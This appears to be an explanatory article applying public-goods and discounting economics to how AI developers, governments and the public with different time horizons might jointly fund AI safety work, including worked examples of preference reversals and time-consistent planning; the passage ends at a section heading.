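# Shared AI safety investment among actors with different time horizons

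## Shared safety investment and actors with different time horizons

AI safety work is the research, testing and institution-building that aims to keep AI models from causing harm. The companies that develop the most capable models, the governments that oversee those companies, and the public all have a large stake in this work and gain when it succeeds, but they do not look equally far ahead. A company preparing its next release, a minister facing an election and a parent thinking about a child's adulthood can agree on every fact about a safety project and still disagree on whether to fund it this year. Shared safety investment is the problem of how such a group should fund the work together, given that a plan that simply averages their views tends to break down later. The tools for addressing it come from the economic theories of public goods and discounting.

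### What is public about safety work, and what is not

Economists classify goods by whether an owner can keep others from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. An oil reserve meets both conditions, which makes it a private good. Ocean fish can run out, but no country can keep others from catching them. An academic journal can exclude non-subscribers, but one person reading an article doesn't leave less for other readers. A stable climate is a public good because no one can be excluded from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues use these examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, where they ask how well the term "public good" fits work on AI.

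Safety knowledge fits the definition of a public good well. If a laboratory publishes a better way to find out what is going on inside a model, every other laboratory can use the method without leaving the first with less of it. Patents and secrecy can slow the spread, but they seldom stop it in a field where open publication is common. Excluding anyone from the resulting protection is even harder, because a lower risk of a worldwide accident benefits everyone, including those who invested nothing.

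That is also why markets supply too little of it. The company that does the work bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so each company has a reason to wait for the others, which economists call free-riding. However, an actor with enough money and enough at stake may pay for a public good even if no one else does, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could be in that position on AI safety.

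Safety work uses compute (the processing power that trains and runs models), research money and specialised staff, which are all private goods in the economist's sense. An engineer who spends the week on a safety test cannot spend it on a product. The skill to apply a published method may also be scarce, even when the method is free. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, or need a very capable model to work at all, so a developer or a state that shares them may be giving away a competitive advantage. The actors can all benefit from the results at once, but they still have to settle who gives up which scarce inputs, and when.

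### A stock that costs first and pays later

The timing matters because safety work accumulates. Trained evaluators, test libraries and incident-reporting channels last beyond the year in which they were funded, and later work builds on them. The shared safety stock is the total of the knowledge, tests, people and institutions that benefit every actor. This stock also wears out, since a test that exposed the faults of one generation of models may be too easy for the next. Blomquist and colleagues note that shared safety tools, unlike a natural commons, are human creations that need active maintenance.

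A joint evaluation team can spend the whole year clearing models for release, which everybody wants now, or it can set aside some months to write harder tests and train new staff. Those months are its investment share, the part of the stock's yearly yield that goes back into the stock. The investment immediately delays releases or reduces their scrutiny, and it brings benefits only when the new tests and staff are ready.

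Economists have a standard way to describe such a situation. Millner and Heal (2014), in *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts*, study a group whose members own one asset in common and differ only in how they weigh the future. The asset grows at a constant rate r and shrinks by whatever the members take out of it:

yearly change in the stock = r × stock − total consumption of all members

The paper's examples are families, business partners and countries with a sovereign wealth fund. The model fits AI safety well on the main point, that whatever the group uses today cannot grow for tomorrow. It fits less well in treating one member's consumption as lost to the others, because a published safety result is open to all of them. The actors instead use up the time of people and machines that could have enlarged the stock.

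### Discount factors and discount rates

How much an actor wants to set aside depends on how much it values later benefits today. The discount factor, written δ, is the value an actor puts today on one unit of benefit a year from now. An actor with δ = 0.95 values one unit in a year the same as 0.95 units today. The factor applies once for each year of delay, so a unit t years away is worth δ^t today. The discount rate expresses the same preference as a yearly percentage. Since δ = 1 / (1 + rate), a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a rate of about 5.3%. A patient actor has a high factor and a low rate.

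This example has three actors: AI developers, treated as one, with an annual discount factor of 0.80, a government with 0.95, and the public with 0.98. These factors are assumptions, as is the equal weight of one third given to each actor's welfare. A benefit of 100 units that arrives in ten years is worth 10.7 units today to the developers (100 × 0.80^10), 59.9 to the government and 81.7 to the public. The public values a benefit one year away about a fifth more highly than the developers do, and a benefit ten years away more than seven times as highly.

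Suppose a joint project costs 120 units today and gives each of the three actors 100 units in ten years. No actor would pay for it alone, since even the public values its own return at only 81.7 units today. Together they value it at 152.3, so it is worth doing. But if they split the bill evenly, at 40 each, the public gains 41.7 and the government 19.9, while the developers lose 29.3, because they discount the same future return more heavily. All three would gain if the developers paid 10, the government 45 and the public 65, though the two more patient actors would then pay more than nine tenths of the cost.

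### Why a horizon may be short

A low discount factor can have different causes, and which one applies matters. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance from the British finance ministry for officials who appraise public spending, gives a figure for each. In February 2026 the ministry's standard rate was 3.5% a year after inflation, made up of 0.5% for impatience, 1.0% for catastrophic risk and 2.0% for economic growth.

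Pure impatience is the preference for having a benefit sooner simply because it is sooner. People have long disagreed about whether a society should act on it. Millner and Heal recount that the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928, at least when applied to other people's wellbeing. Tjalling Koopmans later objected that if the rate of pure impatience is close to zero, the present generation may have to save everything it earns for its descendants, who by the same reasoning must save everything too.

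An actor may also discount future benefits because it may not be around to receive them. If an actor would otherwise have a discount factor of 0.98 but faces a chance p each year of dropping out, its factor becomes 0.98 × (1 − p). If a developer as patient as the public saw an 18% chance each year of losing its place in the race, it would behave as if its factor were about 0.80. A minister who may leave office discounts in the same way if they care only about benefits that arrive during their term.

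A joint plan should treat losing a race and suffering a catastrophe differently, even though they enter that formula in the same way. When one developer falls behind, others still enjoy the safety benefit, but a catastrophe that kills the beneficiaries eliminates it. The group therefore has a reason to discount for catastrophe that it does not have for one member falling behind. It should still do so carefully, because the chance of an AI catastrophe depends partly on safety investment. An actor who dismisses the 2040s as too dangerous to plan for is treating as fixed a risk that the investment could reduce.

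Disasters that people survive have the opposite effect on the discount rate. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review commissioned by the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) argue that the prospect of rare but severe economic shocks should lower the rate, by half a percentage point in their estimate. Their reason for saving more is that a society that has become much poorer benefits more from each unit of help. They recommend a rate of 1.5%, against 3% for ordinary projects, for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that bring the most benefit when things go badly, such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism. They do not discuss AI, but work that prevents or contains a large AI accident has much the same pattern of benefits, and an official who accepted the comparison would apply the lower rate to it.

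Growth is the remaining reason to discount the future. If people will be richer later, an extra pound will matter less to them than it does to people now. Economists account for this by multiplying the expected growth of consumption per head by a number for how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. HM Treasury set growth at 2% and that number at 1, which means that a person with twice the income gets half as much from an additional pound. The result is sensitive to how much growth one expects from AI. If growth were 10% a year, the same formula would raise the discount rate from 3.5% to 11.5% and cut the present value of 100 units in ten years from 71 to 34.

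That reasoning holds for goods and money but not for lives, because an added year of life is worth no less to a rich person than to a poor one. The ministry's guidance therefore discounted effects on health at 1.5%. Freeman and Groom would drop the separate rate, convert health into money and let its monetary value rise with incomes. If that value rises 2% a year, the answer hardly changes. Either way, someone who values safety work mainly for the deaths it prevents has little reason to discount it because of economic growth.

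### How far horizons differ in practice

Estimates of people's patience vary widely. Millner and Heal cite a literature survey in which estimated discount rates ranged from minus 6% a year, which implies a preference for waiting, to infinity. Much of that spread comes from differences in method, so a study that asked everyone the same questions is more informative.

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports results from the Global Preference Survey, which measured patience among 80,000 people in 76 countries. Each respondent chose five times between a hypothetical payment today and a larger one in twelve months, with amounts scaled to local incomes. After each answer, the interviewer raised or lowered the later payment to find the amount at which the respondent valued the two options equally. The researchers gave these choices 71% of the weight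 in a patience score and gave self-rated willingness to wait the other 29%.

Average patience in the United States, Canada and Australia was 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean, while in South America it was 0.21 below. But differences between countries accounted for only 13.5% of the variation in patience, and the rest was between people in the same country. Some of the variation within countries must be noise, since a handful of answers measures one person's patience less precisely than a thousand interviews measure a national average. Even so, treating the public as having a single discount factor is a considerable simplification. The survey also doesn't supply a value for that factor, because its score only shows how patient people are relative to the world average.

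Economists who study discounting disagree less about the rate governments should use. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked over 200 of them to recommend a discount rate, after inflation and excluding project risk, for public projects with effects beyond a century. The median answer was 2%, and answers ranged from 0% to 10%. More than three quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. They disagreed more about how much to discount for pure impatience. The most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%, so a sizeable minority recommended a rate well above zero. These recommendations for public policy reveal little about how patient the experts are with their own money.

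Official discount rates have been moving in different directions. The United Kingdom cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in autumn 2026. Parashuraman reported the decision for Reuters on 4 September, and HM Treasury added the change to *The Green Book* (2013), its manual for appraising public projects, on 28 October. Freeman and Groom had recommended 3%, adding 1 percentage point to a risk-free rate of 2% because most projects tend to pay off when the economy is already doing well.

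In the United States, the main guidance on appraising regulations is Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version has agencies use discount rates of 3% and 7%. A 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2%, but OMB rescinded it in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 version, according to *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* by the economist Cordes (2026). Cordes had reviewed the draft revision for OMB and thought its proposed rate was too low, suggesting about 3%, with alternatives from 2% up to 4 or 5%. OMB also publishes discount rates every year, but limits them to leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness comparisons; they do not apply to regulations or to the costs and benefits of public investment (OMB, 2026).

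Governments instruct analysts to use an official discount rate, but ministers and legislators can ignore the resulting analysis. A government that appraises roads at 3% may still put off safety spending until after an election.

For companies, the nearest equivalent is the required return, the yearly return managers must expect from a project before they will fund it. The American 7% is a rough guide to its size, because OMB based that figure on returns in private markets. Cordes calculates that 7% after tax and inflation corresponds to 11% before tax, or 14% when 3% inflation is included, and considers such figures too high for this century. Required returns also overstate impatience, because they include a premium for the risk that the project fails.

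None of this evidence is about AI developers. The surveys covered households and economists, the official rates are for civil servants, and the 7% describes American capital in general. Any discount factor for developers is therefore an assumption, and 0.80 is a strong one because it implies a discount rate of 25% a year after inflation, more than twice the pre-tax return that Cordes finds too high.

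| Actor or rate | Rate per year | Discount factor | Value today of 100 units in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (assumed) | 25.0% | 0.80 | 10.7 |
| Private return before tax, from Cordes | 11.0% | 0.90 | 35.2 |
| US regulation, higher rate | 7.0% | 0.93 | 50.8 |
| Government (assumed) | 5.3% | 0.95 | 59.9 |
| US regulation, lower rate; UK headline rate | 3.0% | 0.97 | 74.4 |
| Public (assumed) | 2.0% | 0.98 | 81.7 |
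| Median expert in Drupp and colleagues | 2.0% | 0.98 | 82.0 |
| UK social insurance projects, as Freeman and Groom recommend | 1.5% | 0.99 | 86.2 |

The public is assumed to be about as patient as the median expert thinks governments should be, which probably overstates the public's patience. The government's assumed discount rate is higher than the rate in British guidance and falls between the two American rates, which makes a modest allowance for electoral pressure.

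Developers need not have the lowest discount factor. A developer whose owners are as patient as the public, and who see only a 2% chance each year of losing their position, would have a factor of 0.96, slightly above the government's. An equally patient minister who expects a 25% chance each year of leaving office, and cares about nothing after that, has a factor of about 0.74, below the developers' 0.80.

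## Why combining different discount rates makes plans unstable

An actor that applies the same discount factor every year has no reason to revise its own plans. If the government in the example now prefers 1.07 units of benefit in year 11 to 1 unit in year 10, it will still do so when year 10 arrives. But a planner who adds up the welfare of several such actors with different discount factors in the most obvious way will change course as time passes, even if none of the actors does.

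### How the reversal happens

A planner here means a decision-maker, real or imagined, who maximises a weighted sum of the actors' welfare. With equal weights for the developers, the government and the public, and a benefit that all three share, one unit t years away is worth the mean of their three valuations:

D(t) = (0.80^t + 0.95^t + 0.98^t) / 3

The joint evaluation team proposes to spend some of its time in year 10 writing harder tests. This would give up 1 unit of benefit in year 10 and gain 1.07 units in year 11. In year 0, the planner values a unit in year 10 at 0.508 and a unit in year 11 at 0.485, a ratio of 0.956. The 1.07 units are worth 1.02 units of year-10 benefit, so the planner approves. In year 10, the planner applies the same formula again. The loss is now immediate and the gain a year away, so the ratio is the plain average of the three factors, 0.91. The 1.07 units are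 now worth only 0.97, so the planner refuses.

Each actor holds the same view of the proposal in year 0 and year 10. The developers oppose it because 1.07 units a year later are worth only 0.86 to them, while the government and the public support it. In year 0, the developers care very little about anything that happens in year 10, so their loss barely affects the planner's sum. In year 10, their loss of 0.144 units counts in full and is larger than the government's gain of 0.017 and the public's gain of 0.049 combined.

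The table shows how the planner's view depends on how far in the future the cost falls. An actor's share is the fraction it contributes to the planner's total valuation of a unit at that distance.

| Years until the cost | Developers' share | Government's share | Public's share | Planner's discount rate over the following year | Value of 1.07 units one year after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
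| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 9.9% | 0.974 |
| 5 | 16% | 39% | 45% | 6.5% | 1.005 |
| 10 | 7% | 39% | 54% | 4.7% | 1.022 |
| 20 | 1% | 35% | 64% | 3.3% | 1.035 |
| 50 | 0% | 17% | 83% | 2.6% | 1.043 |

The planner still supports the proposal in year 5 but no longer does by year 6, four years before year 10, because the value has fallen just below 1.

Only projects with middling returns are approved and later cancelled. The year-10 proposal has to return at least 4.7% to pass when judged in year 0, and at least 9.9% when judged in year 10. A project that returns 15% passes on both dates, and one that returns 3% fails on both. For projects between the two thresholds, the damage can go beyond a single cancellation. If the team can make the same trade every year, the planner refuses it each year and schedules it for five or more years ahead, so the investment is always planned but never made.

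Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this pattern is general. Whenever a planner puts positive weight on at least two actors who have different discount factors but otherwise value benefits alike, the planner becomes more patient as the two dates being compared move further away. Economists call this present bias. In their example, a couple with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 together prefer 10 units today to 15 tomorrow, but prefer 15 units in two days to 10 tomorrow. If a population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a unit t periods away is 1/(1 + t). Psychologists and economists call this curve hyperbolic discounting and often use it to describe impulsive individuals, but here it results from averaging people who are not impulsive.

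### Time consistency, time invariance and stationarity

The planner's behaviour has three properties that are easy to confuse. To tell them apart, it helps to compare how the planner responds to the same trade, 1 unit for 1.07 units a year later, in three situations.

| Year of the decision | Year of the cost | Year of the benefit | Answer of the planner with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
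| 0 | 10 | 11 | Approves |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | Refuses |

Preferences are stationary if a planner deciding in a single year, such as year 0, gives the same answer whether a trade is immediate or ten years off. They are time consistent if the planner judges a trade fixed for year 10 the same way in year 0 and in year 10. They are time invariant if the planner uses the same rule every year, counting from the present, so that an immediate trade gets the same answer in year 0 as in year 10.

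*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) shows that any two of these properties imply the third. Each property requires two of the three answers in the table to match. So if the two year-0 answers match, and the two answers about an immediate trade match, all three are the same and the planner is also time-consistent. The other combinations work the same way. Halevy states the result for single dated payments, and *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) extends it to streams of benefits.

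The planner with equal weights is time-invariant but neither time-consistent nor stationary. A planner can instead be time-consistent, though still not stationary, by changing the weights every year in proportion to each actor's discount factor. In the example, the weights in year 10 would be the shares in the first table: 7% for the developers, 39% for the government and 54% for the public. The planner would then still approve the team's proposal. Millner and Heal prove that no other weights achieve time consistency, so a planner who keeps counting actors with different horizons equally cannot be time-consistent.

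### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A simpler fix would be to average the discount factors instead of the actors' welfare. The planner would then use 0.91 for every year, as a single person would, and would never reverse a decision. But this planner can reject a programme that every actor wants.

Suppose a planner considers only the developers, whose discount factor is 0.80, and the public, whose factor is 0.98, and uses the average, 0.89. A programme adds 79 units to a large steady flow of benefits now, removes 178 units in a year and adds 100 units in two years. It is worth 79 − 0.80 × 178 + 0.64 × 100 = 0.6 units to the developers, and also 0.6 units to the public. The planner calculates a loss of 0.2 units and rejects it. The developers favour the programme for its early gain and the public for its late gain, but the planner's intermediate factor puts relatively more weight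 on the loss in the middle.

The same construction proves the point for any two actors. Let their factors be a and b, and let the planner use a single factor d that lies between them. Consider a programme that adds d² − η units now, removes 2d units in a year and adds 1 unit in two years, where η is a small positive number. Someone with discount factor δ values it at

d² − η − 2dδ + δ² = (δ − d)² − η

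For the planner, δ equals d, so the value is −η, a loss. For the actors, the squared term is positive, so both gain if η is small enough. A discount factor outside the range from a to b also fails, because a planner more patient than both actors will accept some delayed rewards that both would refuse, and a planner less patient than both will refuse some that both would accept. The planner's discount factor must therefore equal a or b.

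Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) shows that when actors' discount factors differ, a planner can respect unanimity and be time consistent only by being dictatorial. Respecting unanimity means that if all actors prefer one stream of benefits to another, so does the planner. By an older result of Koopmans, what the paper calls time consistency forces the planner to discount at one constant factor.

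"Dictatorial" is a technical term here, meaning that the planner's ranking always matches that of one actor, or of several actors with the same discount factor, however much the others would lose. That actor may differ from group to group. In the example, the planner would have to use a discount factor of 0.80, 0.95 or 0.98. At 0.98, the planner would approve the evaluation team's proposal in year 0 and in year 10, giving no weight to the developers' objection either time.

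Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, reached a related result for planners who respect unanimity and disregard the past. Such a planner can be time-consistent only if each actor's welfare is a sum over periods and the planner maximises a weighted sum of the actors' welfare. Stationarity also requires all actors to share the same constant discount rate. Jackson and Yariv explain that Zuber let each actor have a separate stream of consumption, while they assumed that the actors share at least part of it. A shared stream gives the planner fewer ways to compensate anyone, so their theorem needed a different proof. Their assumption also fits safety knowledge better, because such knowledge benefits everyone at once.

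Millner and Heal object to how Jackson and Yariv describe their result. Jackson and Yariv use "time consistency" to mean the combination of stationarity and time invariance, as those terms are used above. Their theorem therefore proves that no planner can respect unanimity, count actors with different horizons and apply the same rule every year without reversals. It does not prove that every fair plan must break down, because it does not cover a planner whose weights shift over time.

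Ignoring unanimity may also do little harm in practice. In the two-actor example, the planner who used 0.89 passed up gains of 0.6 units for each actor on a programme that moved 178 units. If a project has a single cost and a single later benefit, a planner using an average discount factor never overrules a unanimous group. The conflict arises only when costs and benefits fall on at least three dates, though most safety programmes have more than that. Voting is not a reliable solution either. A majority of two to one would approve the team's proposal in both years, but Jackson and Yariv show that with a wide enough choice of programmes, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

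### Where a binding plan would lead

If the planner could bind all later decisions, the approval given in year 0 would stand. Economists call this policy the commitment plan. It prevents reversals, but it also fixes in advance the changes in influence shown in the first table. The developers' influence falls from a third to 7% for decisions that take effect in year 10 and to 1% for those in year 20. The government's influence lasts longer, but it shrinks by about 3% a year relative to the public's and drops below 1% after roughly 150 years, leaving the public, the most patient actor, with nearly all the influence.

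For a shared benefit, this affects only the timing. Everyone receives the same stream, on a schedule that suits the public. If the planner also divides something private, such as compute or money, the less patient actors' portions shrink as well. If doubling an actor's consumption is worth the same to it at every level, the planner divides consumption in proportion to weight × δ^t, so the percentages in the first table are also the actors' shares of total consumption. The developers' share falls from a third to about 1% after twenty years.

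In 1928, Frank Ramsey conjectured that in an economy of people with different degrees of patience, the most patient would end up owning all the capital while everyone else lived at subsistence level. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes how two economists later made this precise. In 1980, Robert Becker studied an economy without borrowing. The less patient keep at least part of their wages, but the most patient own all the capital, and their discount factor determines the interest rate. Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that if people can borrow freely against their future income, the less patient do so to consume more early on, and the repayments eventually drive their consumption to zero or towards it.

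Bewley's outcome is efficient in the economist's sense that no one could be better off over their whole life without someone else being worse off. The impatient get the extra early consumption they wanted. Even a small difference in patience leads to this outcome, though more slowly. But the outcome makes the commitment plan hard to believe in, because by year 20 the developers' gains are in the past and they have good reason to demand a new division. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, point out that requiring everyone's consent to any change would protect the plan, because the public would refuse. However, developers who own the machines could ignore the refusal.

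The same shift in shares explains why a group's discount rate is lower for more distant years. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study a group that receives a fixed income in each period, cannot store it and divides it efficiently. The group's discount rate is a mean of its members' rates, weighted by each member's tolerance for ups and downs in consumption, meaning its willingness to accept less in one year for more in another. If this tolerance rises with consumption, as economists usually assume, the patient members' weights rise as their consumption grows, and the group's rate falls.

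In one of their examples, two people have discount rates of 20% and 5% and are both very tolerant of fluctuations. The group's rate stays close to 20% for the first six years, reaches the midpoint after about nine and is close to 5% by year twelve. If the two are less tolerant, the rate declines more gradually, as in the first table. The group in this model cannot invest, so the model is a poor match for a stock of safety knowledge. Heal and Millner let the group manage a resource that grows, and find that the group's discount rate still approaches the lowest individual rate.

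A plan with a falling discount rate becomes unstable if each new planner restarts the schedule. At year 10, for example, a new planner would apply 9.9% to the year ahead, where the original schedule had 4.7%. The plan holds if the rates are tied to the calendar, so that the rate for that year is 4.7% no matter when the plan is reviewed. Gollier and Zeckhauser exclude restarts by assuming that everyone commits at the outset. Without that commitment, a planner who foresees a restart has to treat later planners as players in a game, each able to undo the plan.

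### What people do as planners

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested whether people in the planner's position behave like the planner in the theory. They recruited 60 subjects at a University of California, Los Angeles laboratory. Each subject made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three. The choices determined another participant's earnings, not the subject's own, so subjects had little selfish reason to favour either option.

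In the experiment described in Jackson and Yariv's 2011 draft, coloured tokens stood for dates, so nobody had to wait for money. A blue token was worth 1 cent, a red token δ cents and a grey token δ² cents, where δ differed between members of the group. This let the researchers set each member's patience exactly. In most sessions the subjects saw only the resulting payments, but choices were much the same in extra sessions that showed the tokens and discount factors.

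In one pair of choices, one member had a discount factor of 0.2, another had 0.9, and a third received 80 cents whichever option was chosen. The early option paid the first two members 105 cents each, and the late option paid them 32 and 144. When the researchers moved both options one period later, the early option paid 21 and 95, and the late option paid 6 and 130. A planner who maximises the total would switch from the early option to the late one, as more than a third of the subjects did.

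Over three such pairs, 75% of the subjects were present-biased, meaning that they reversed their choice at least once and were always more patient for later dates when they did. Only one of the 60 chose consistently. The others reversed in the opposite direction or in both. Random choice would almost never produce so many present-biased subjects. Just under a third acted as if they cared only about the total, while the rest also disliked unequal payments.

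The figure of 59 out of 60 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single mismatch in three pairs was enough to count as inconsistent. In Halevy's terms, the experiment tested stationarity, and it shows that people who weigh others' interests tend to value delay differently for near and distant dates. Because the subjects never saw a plan through to its due date, the experiment did not test whether they would break a plan they had made.

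Halevy did ask people to choose again later, though they were choosing for themselves. Students at the University of British Columbia chose between a payment on one date, either $10 or $100, and a slightly different amount a week later. Some choices involved an immediate payment and others a payment four or five weeks away, and when that date arrived the students chose again. Of the 176 students in the analysis, more than half were time-consistent, but a quarter of those did not have stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students did have stationary preferences, so their changes of mind could not have been predicted from their original answers. The actors in the example each keep one discount factor permanently, which makes them more consistent than many real people. A real group may therefore revise its plans for reasons unrelated to averaging.

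## The time-consistent social optimum and its long-run weights

A planner who cannot bind later planners can still predict what they will do and choose the best policy for the current year on that basis. If every year's planner does this and all the predictions are correct, no planner has a reason to revise their choice. This outcome is the time-consistent social optimum. *On time-consistent policy rules for heterogeneous discounting programs* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2016) derives it for actors who differ in patience. In this solution, the impatient actors keep their share of consumption permanently, and the group saves as if it had one discount factor, which is an average of the members' discount factors.

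### A planner for every year

The model runs in yearly steps. At the start of year t the group owns a stock K_t, which here stands for the shared safety stock. It yields F(K_t) during the year, while a fraction η of it wears out. That year's planner divides what is available between the actors' consumption, c_1t to c_nt, and next year's stock:

K_{t+1} = F(K_t) + (1 − η)K_t − (c_1t + … + c_nt)

For the joint evaluation team, consumption is the time spent on clearing models for release.

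The planner whose plans broke down in the previous section is now treated as a sequence of players, one for each year. The planner for year t controls only that year's division but cares about the actors' welfare in all years from t onwards. Every planner uses the same weights λ_i and counts time from its own year.

Drugeon and Wigniolle restrict these players to Markovian rules, which depend only on the current stock. When the stock is K, actor i consumes θ_i(K), and a stock of θ_K(K) remains for next year. A planner who follows such a rule looks at what the team can do today and ignores how it got there and any earlier promises.

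Let J_i(K) be actor i's welfare from this year onwards if the stock is K and all planners follow the rules. It consists of this year's benefit and the discounted welfare from next year onwards:

J_i(K_t) = u_i(c_it) + δ_i J_i(K_{t+1})

Here u_i is the value that actor i gets from a year's consumption. Two weighted sums of these welfare levels drive the model:

W(K) = Σ λ_i J_i(K)

W^Δ(K) = Σ λ_i δ_i J_i(K)

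W is the value of a stock to the planner who is in charge of it. W^Δ is the value of the same stock to the planner of the year before, who is about to hand it over and therefore discounts each actor's future welfare by that actor's own factor. The planner in year t solves

W(K_t) = max { Σ λ_i u_i(c_it) + W^Δ(K_{t+1}) }

If all actors had the same discount factor δ, W^Δ would equal δ × W, and the equation would be the standard one for a single patient saver. When the factors differ, W^Δ is generally not a fixed multiple of W, so successive planners can disagree about how much an addition to the stock is worth.

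At the best choice, moving one more unit from an actor's consumption into the stock brings no gain. This gives one first-order condition per actor, where a prime marks the value of one more unit:

λ_i u_i′(c_it) = W^Δ′(K_{t+1})

The right-hand side is the same for everyone, so actors who have equal weights and value consumption alike consume equal amounts every year, however much their patience differs. With unequal weights and logarithmic utility, consumption is proportional to the weights. Under the commitment plan, by contrast, the developers' share of private consumption almost disappeared. The results differ because here the planner in year 20 divides that year's consumption, which by then is a present benefit that no actor discounts.

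### How patience enters the long run

The same problem shows how far the group builds up its stock. One more unit at the start of year t adds R(K_t) = F′(K_t) + 1 − η units to what the planner can distribute, counting both the extra yield and the part of the unit that has not worn out. Each of those units is worth W^Δ′(K_{t+1}), so

W′(K_t) = R(K_t) × W^Δ′(K_{t+1})

Once the stock has settled at a constant level, the K on both sides is the same and the equation becomes R = 1/δ̄, with

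δ̄ = W^Δ′ / W′ = Σ δ_i × [λ_i J_i′ / Σ λ_j J_j′]

This δ̄ is the effective discount factor, the single factor that reproduces the time-consistent social optimum. The term in square brackets is actor i's long-run weight in it. Economists call a condition of the form R = 1/δ a modified golden rule: the group adds to its stock until the return on one more unit just makes up for the delay. Under the commitment plan, δ is eventually the discount factor of the most patient actor. In the generalised golden rule of Drugeon and Wigniolle, δ̄ depends on every actor's discount factor, and they prove that it lies strictly between the lowest and the highest.

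An actor's long-run weight depends on J_i′, which is what one more unit of stock is worth to that actor. Differentiating the equation for J_i at the settled stock gives

J_i′ = u_i′ θ_i′ + δ_i θ_K′ J_i′, and therefore J_i′ = u_i′ θ_i′ / (1 − δ_i θ_K′)

Here θ_i′ is the part of an extra unit of stock that actor i consumes in the same year, and θ_K′ is the addition to next year's stock. Since λ_i u_i′ is equal for all actors, it cancels, which leaves

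long-run weight of actor i = [θ_i′ / (1 − δ_i θ_K′)] / Σ_j [θ_j′ / (1 − δ_j θ_K′)]

Suppose the actors consume equally. If an extra unit of the safety stock leaves nothing for later years, θ_K′ is zero and all actors have the same weight. The more of that unit carries over, the more the patient actors gain from it compared with the impatient ones, and the greater their weight. A safety stock made of lasting institutions therefore gives the public more weight than one made of tests that are obsolete within a year.

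Before the stock settles, the effective discount factor can change from year to year. Drugeon and Wigniolle show that the whole path still matches that of an ordinary planner who uses the right sequence of factors. Mbodji (2026), in *Time consistent portfolio strategies for a general utility function*, shows something similar for an investor whose discount rate varies over time. The investor's time-consistent strategy would be optimal under a "utility weighted discount rate", which depends on the date and current wealth. In both cases, finding the right factors or rate requires solving the problem first, so a group generally cannot agree on its effective discount factor at the outset and derive the policy from it.

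### The logarithmic case

One set of assumptions makes the effective factor constant and easy to calculate. Each actor values consumption at ln(c), its natural logarithm, so that doubling consumption is worth the same at every level. The yearly yield is

Y = A·K^α

where A is a constant and α, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly returns diminish. At α = 0.5, doubling the stock raises the yield by 41%. At α = 0.9, it raises it by 87%. The old stock wears out completely within the year, so next year's stock has to come entirely out of this year's yield. The weights λ_i add up to 1.

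To solve the model, guess that welfare depends on the stock in the form J_i(K) = a_i ln K + b_i, with constants a_i and b_i. The planner then maximises

Σ λ_i ln c_i + μ ln K_{t+1}, where μ = Σ λ_i δ_i a_i

The first-order conditions are λ_i / c_i = μ / K_{t+1}. Adding them up gives total consumption of K_{t+1} / μ, and since consumption and investment together use up the yield,

c_i = λ_i Y / (1 + μ) and K_{t+1} = Y × μ / (1 + μ)

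The investment share is thus μ / (1 + μ) whatever the size of the stock.

It remains to find a_i. Because next year's stock is a constant fraction of A·K^α, its logarithm is α ln K plus a constant. An increase of 1 in ln K today therefore raises the logarithm of consumption by α this year, α² next year, α³ the year after, and so on. Actor i discounts these gains and values them at

a_i = α + δ_i α² + δ_i² α³ + … = α / (1 − αδ_i)

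This confirms the guess. Substituting it into μ gives μ = Σ λ_i αδ_i / (1 − αδ_i), and adding 1 gives 1 + μ = Σ λ_i / (1 − αδ_i). The investment share is the ratio of the two:

investment share = α·δ̄, with δ̄ = Σ δ_i [λ_i / (1 − αδ_i)] / Σ [λ_j / (1 − αδ_j)]

The long-run weights are the terms λ_i / (1 − αδ_i), scaled to sum to 1. They match the general formula because an extra unit at the settled stock adds exactly α units to next year's stock.

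The result has a simpler reading. An actor who decided alone would invest αδ_i of the yield and consume 1 − αδ_i. Rearranging the formula gives

1 − α·δ̄ = 1 / Σ [λ_i / (1 − αδ_i)]

so the group consumes the weighted harmonic mean of the shares its members would consume on their own. A harmonic mean lies below the ordinary mean unless all the numbers are equal. A group with mixed patience therefore invests somewhat more than the average of its members' wishes.

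Drugeon and Wigniolle first solved this case for two actors. *On Time-Consistent Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2017) extends the solution to any number of actors, who may themselves be present-biased.

### When everyone enjoys the same benefit

In the model, consumption is private, but every actor benefits fully from a lower accident risk. This difference does not change the investment share in the logarithmic case.

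To see why, suppose every actor receives the full amount C that the group does not reinvest, so that the planner maximises Σ λ_i ln C + μ ln K_{t+1}. The weights add up to 1, so the first term is ln C. In the private case, actor i consumed λ_i C, whose logarithm is ln C + ln λ_i, so the first term was ln C plus a constant. The constant does not affect the best choice in this or any later year. The two problems therefore have the same solution for K_{t+1}, the same δ̄ and the same long-run weights.

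The result also holds for the power functions that economists often use instead of the logarithm, provided the actors have equal weights and the same function. It can fail with unequal weights, because an actor's private portion then affects how much the planner gains from giving that actor more.

### What the three actors would invest

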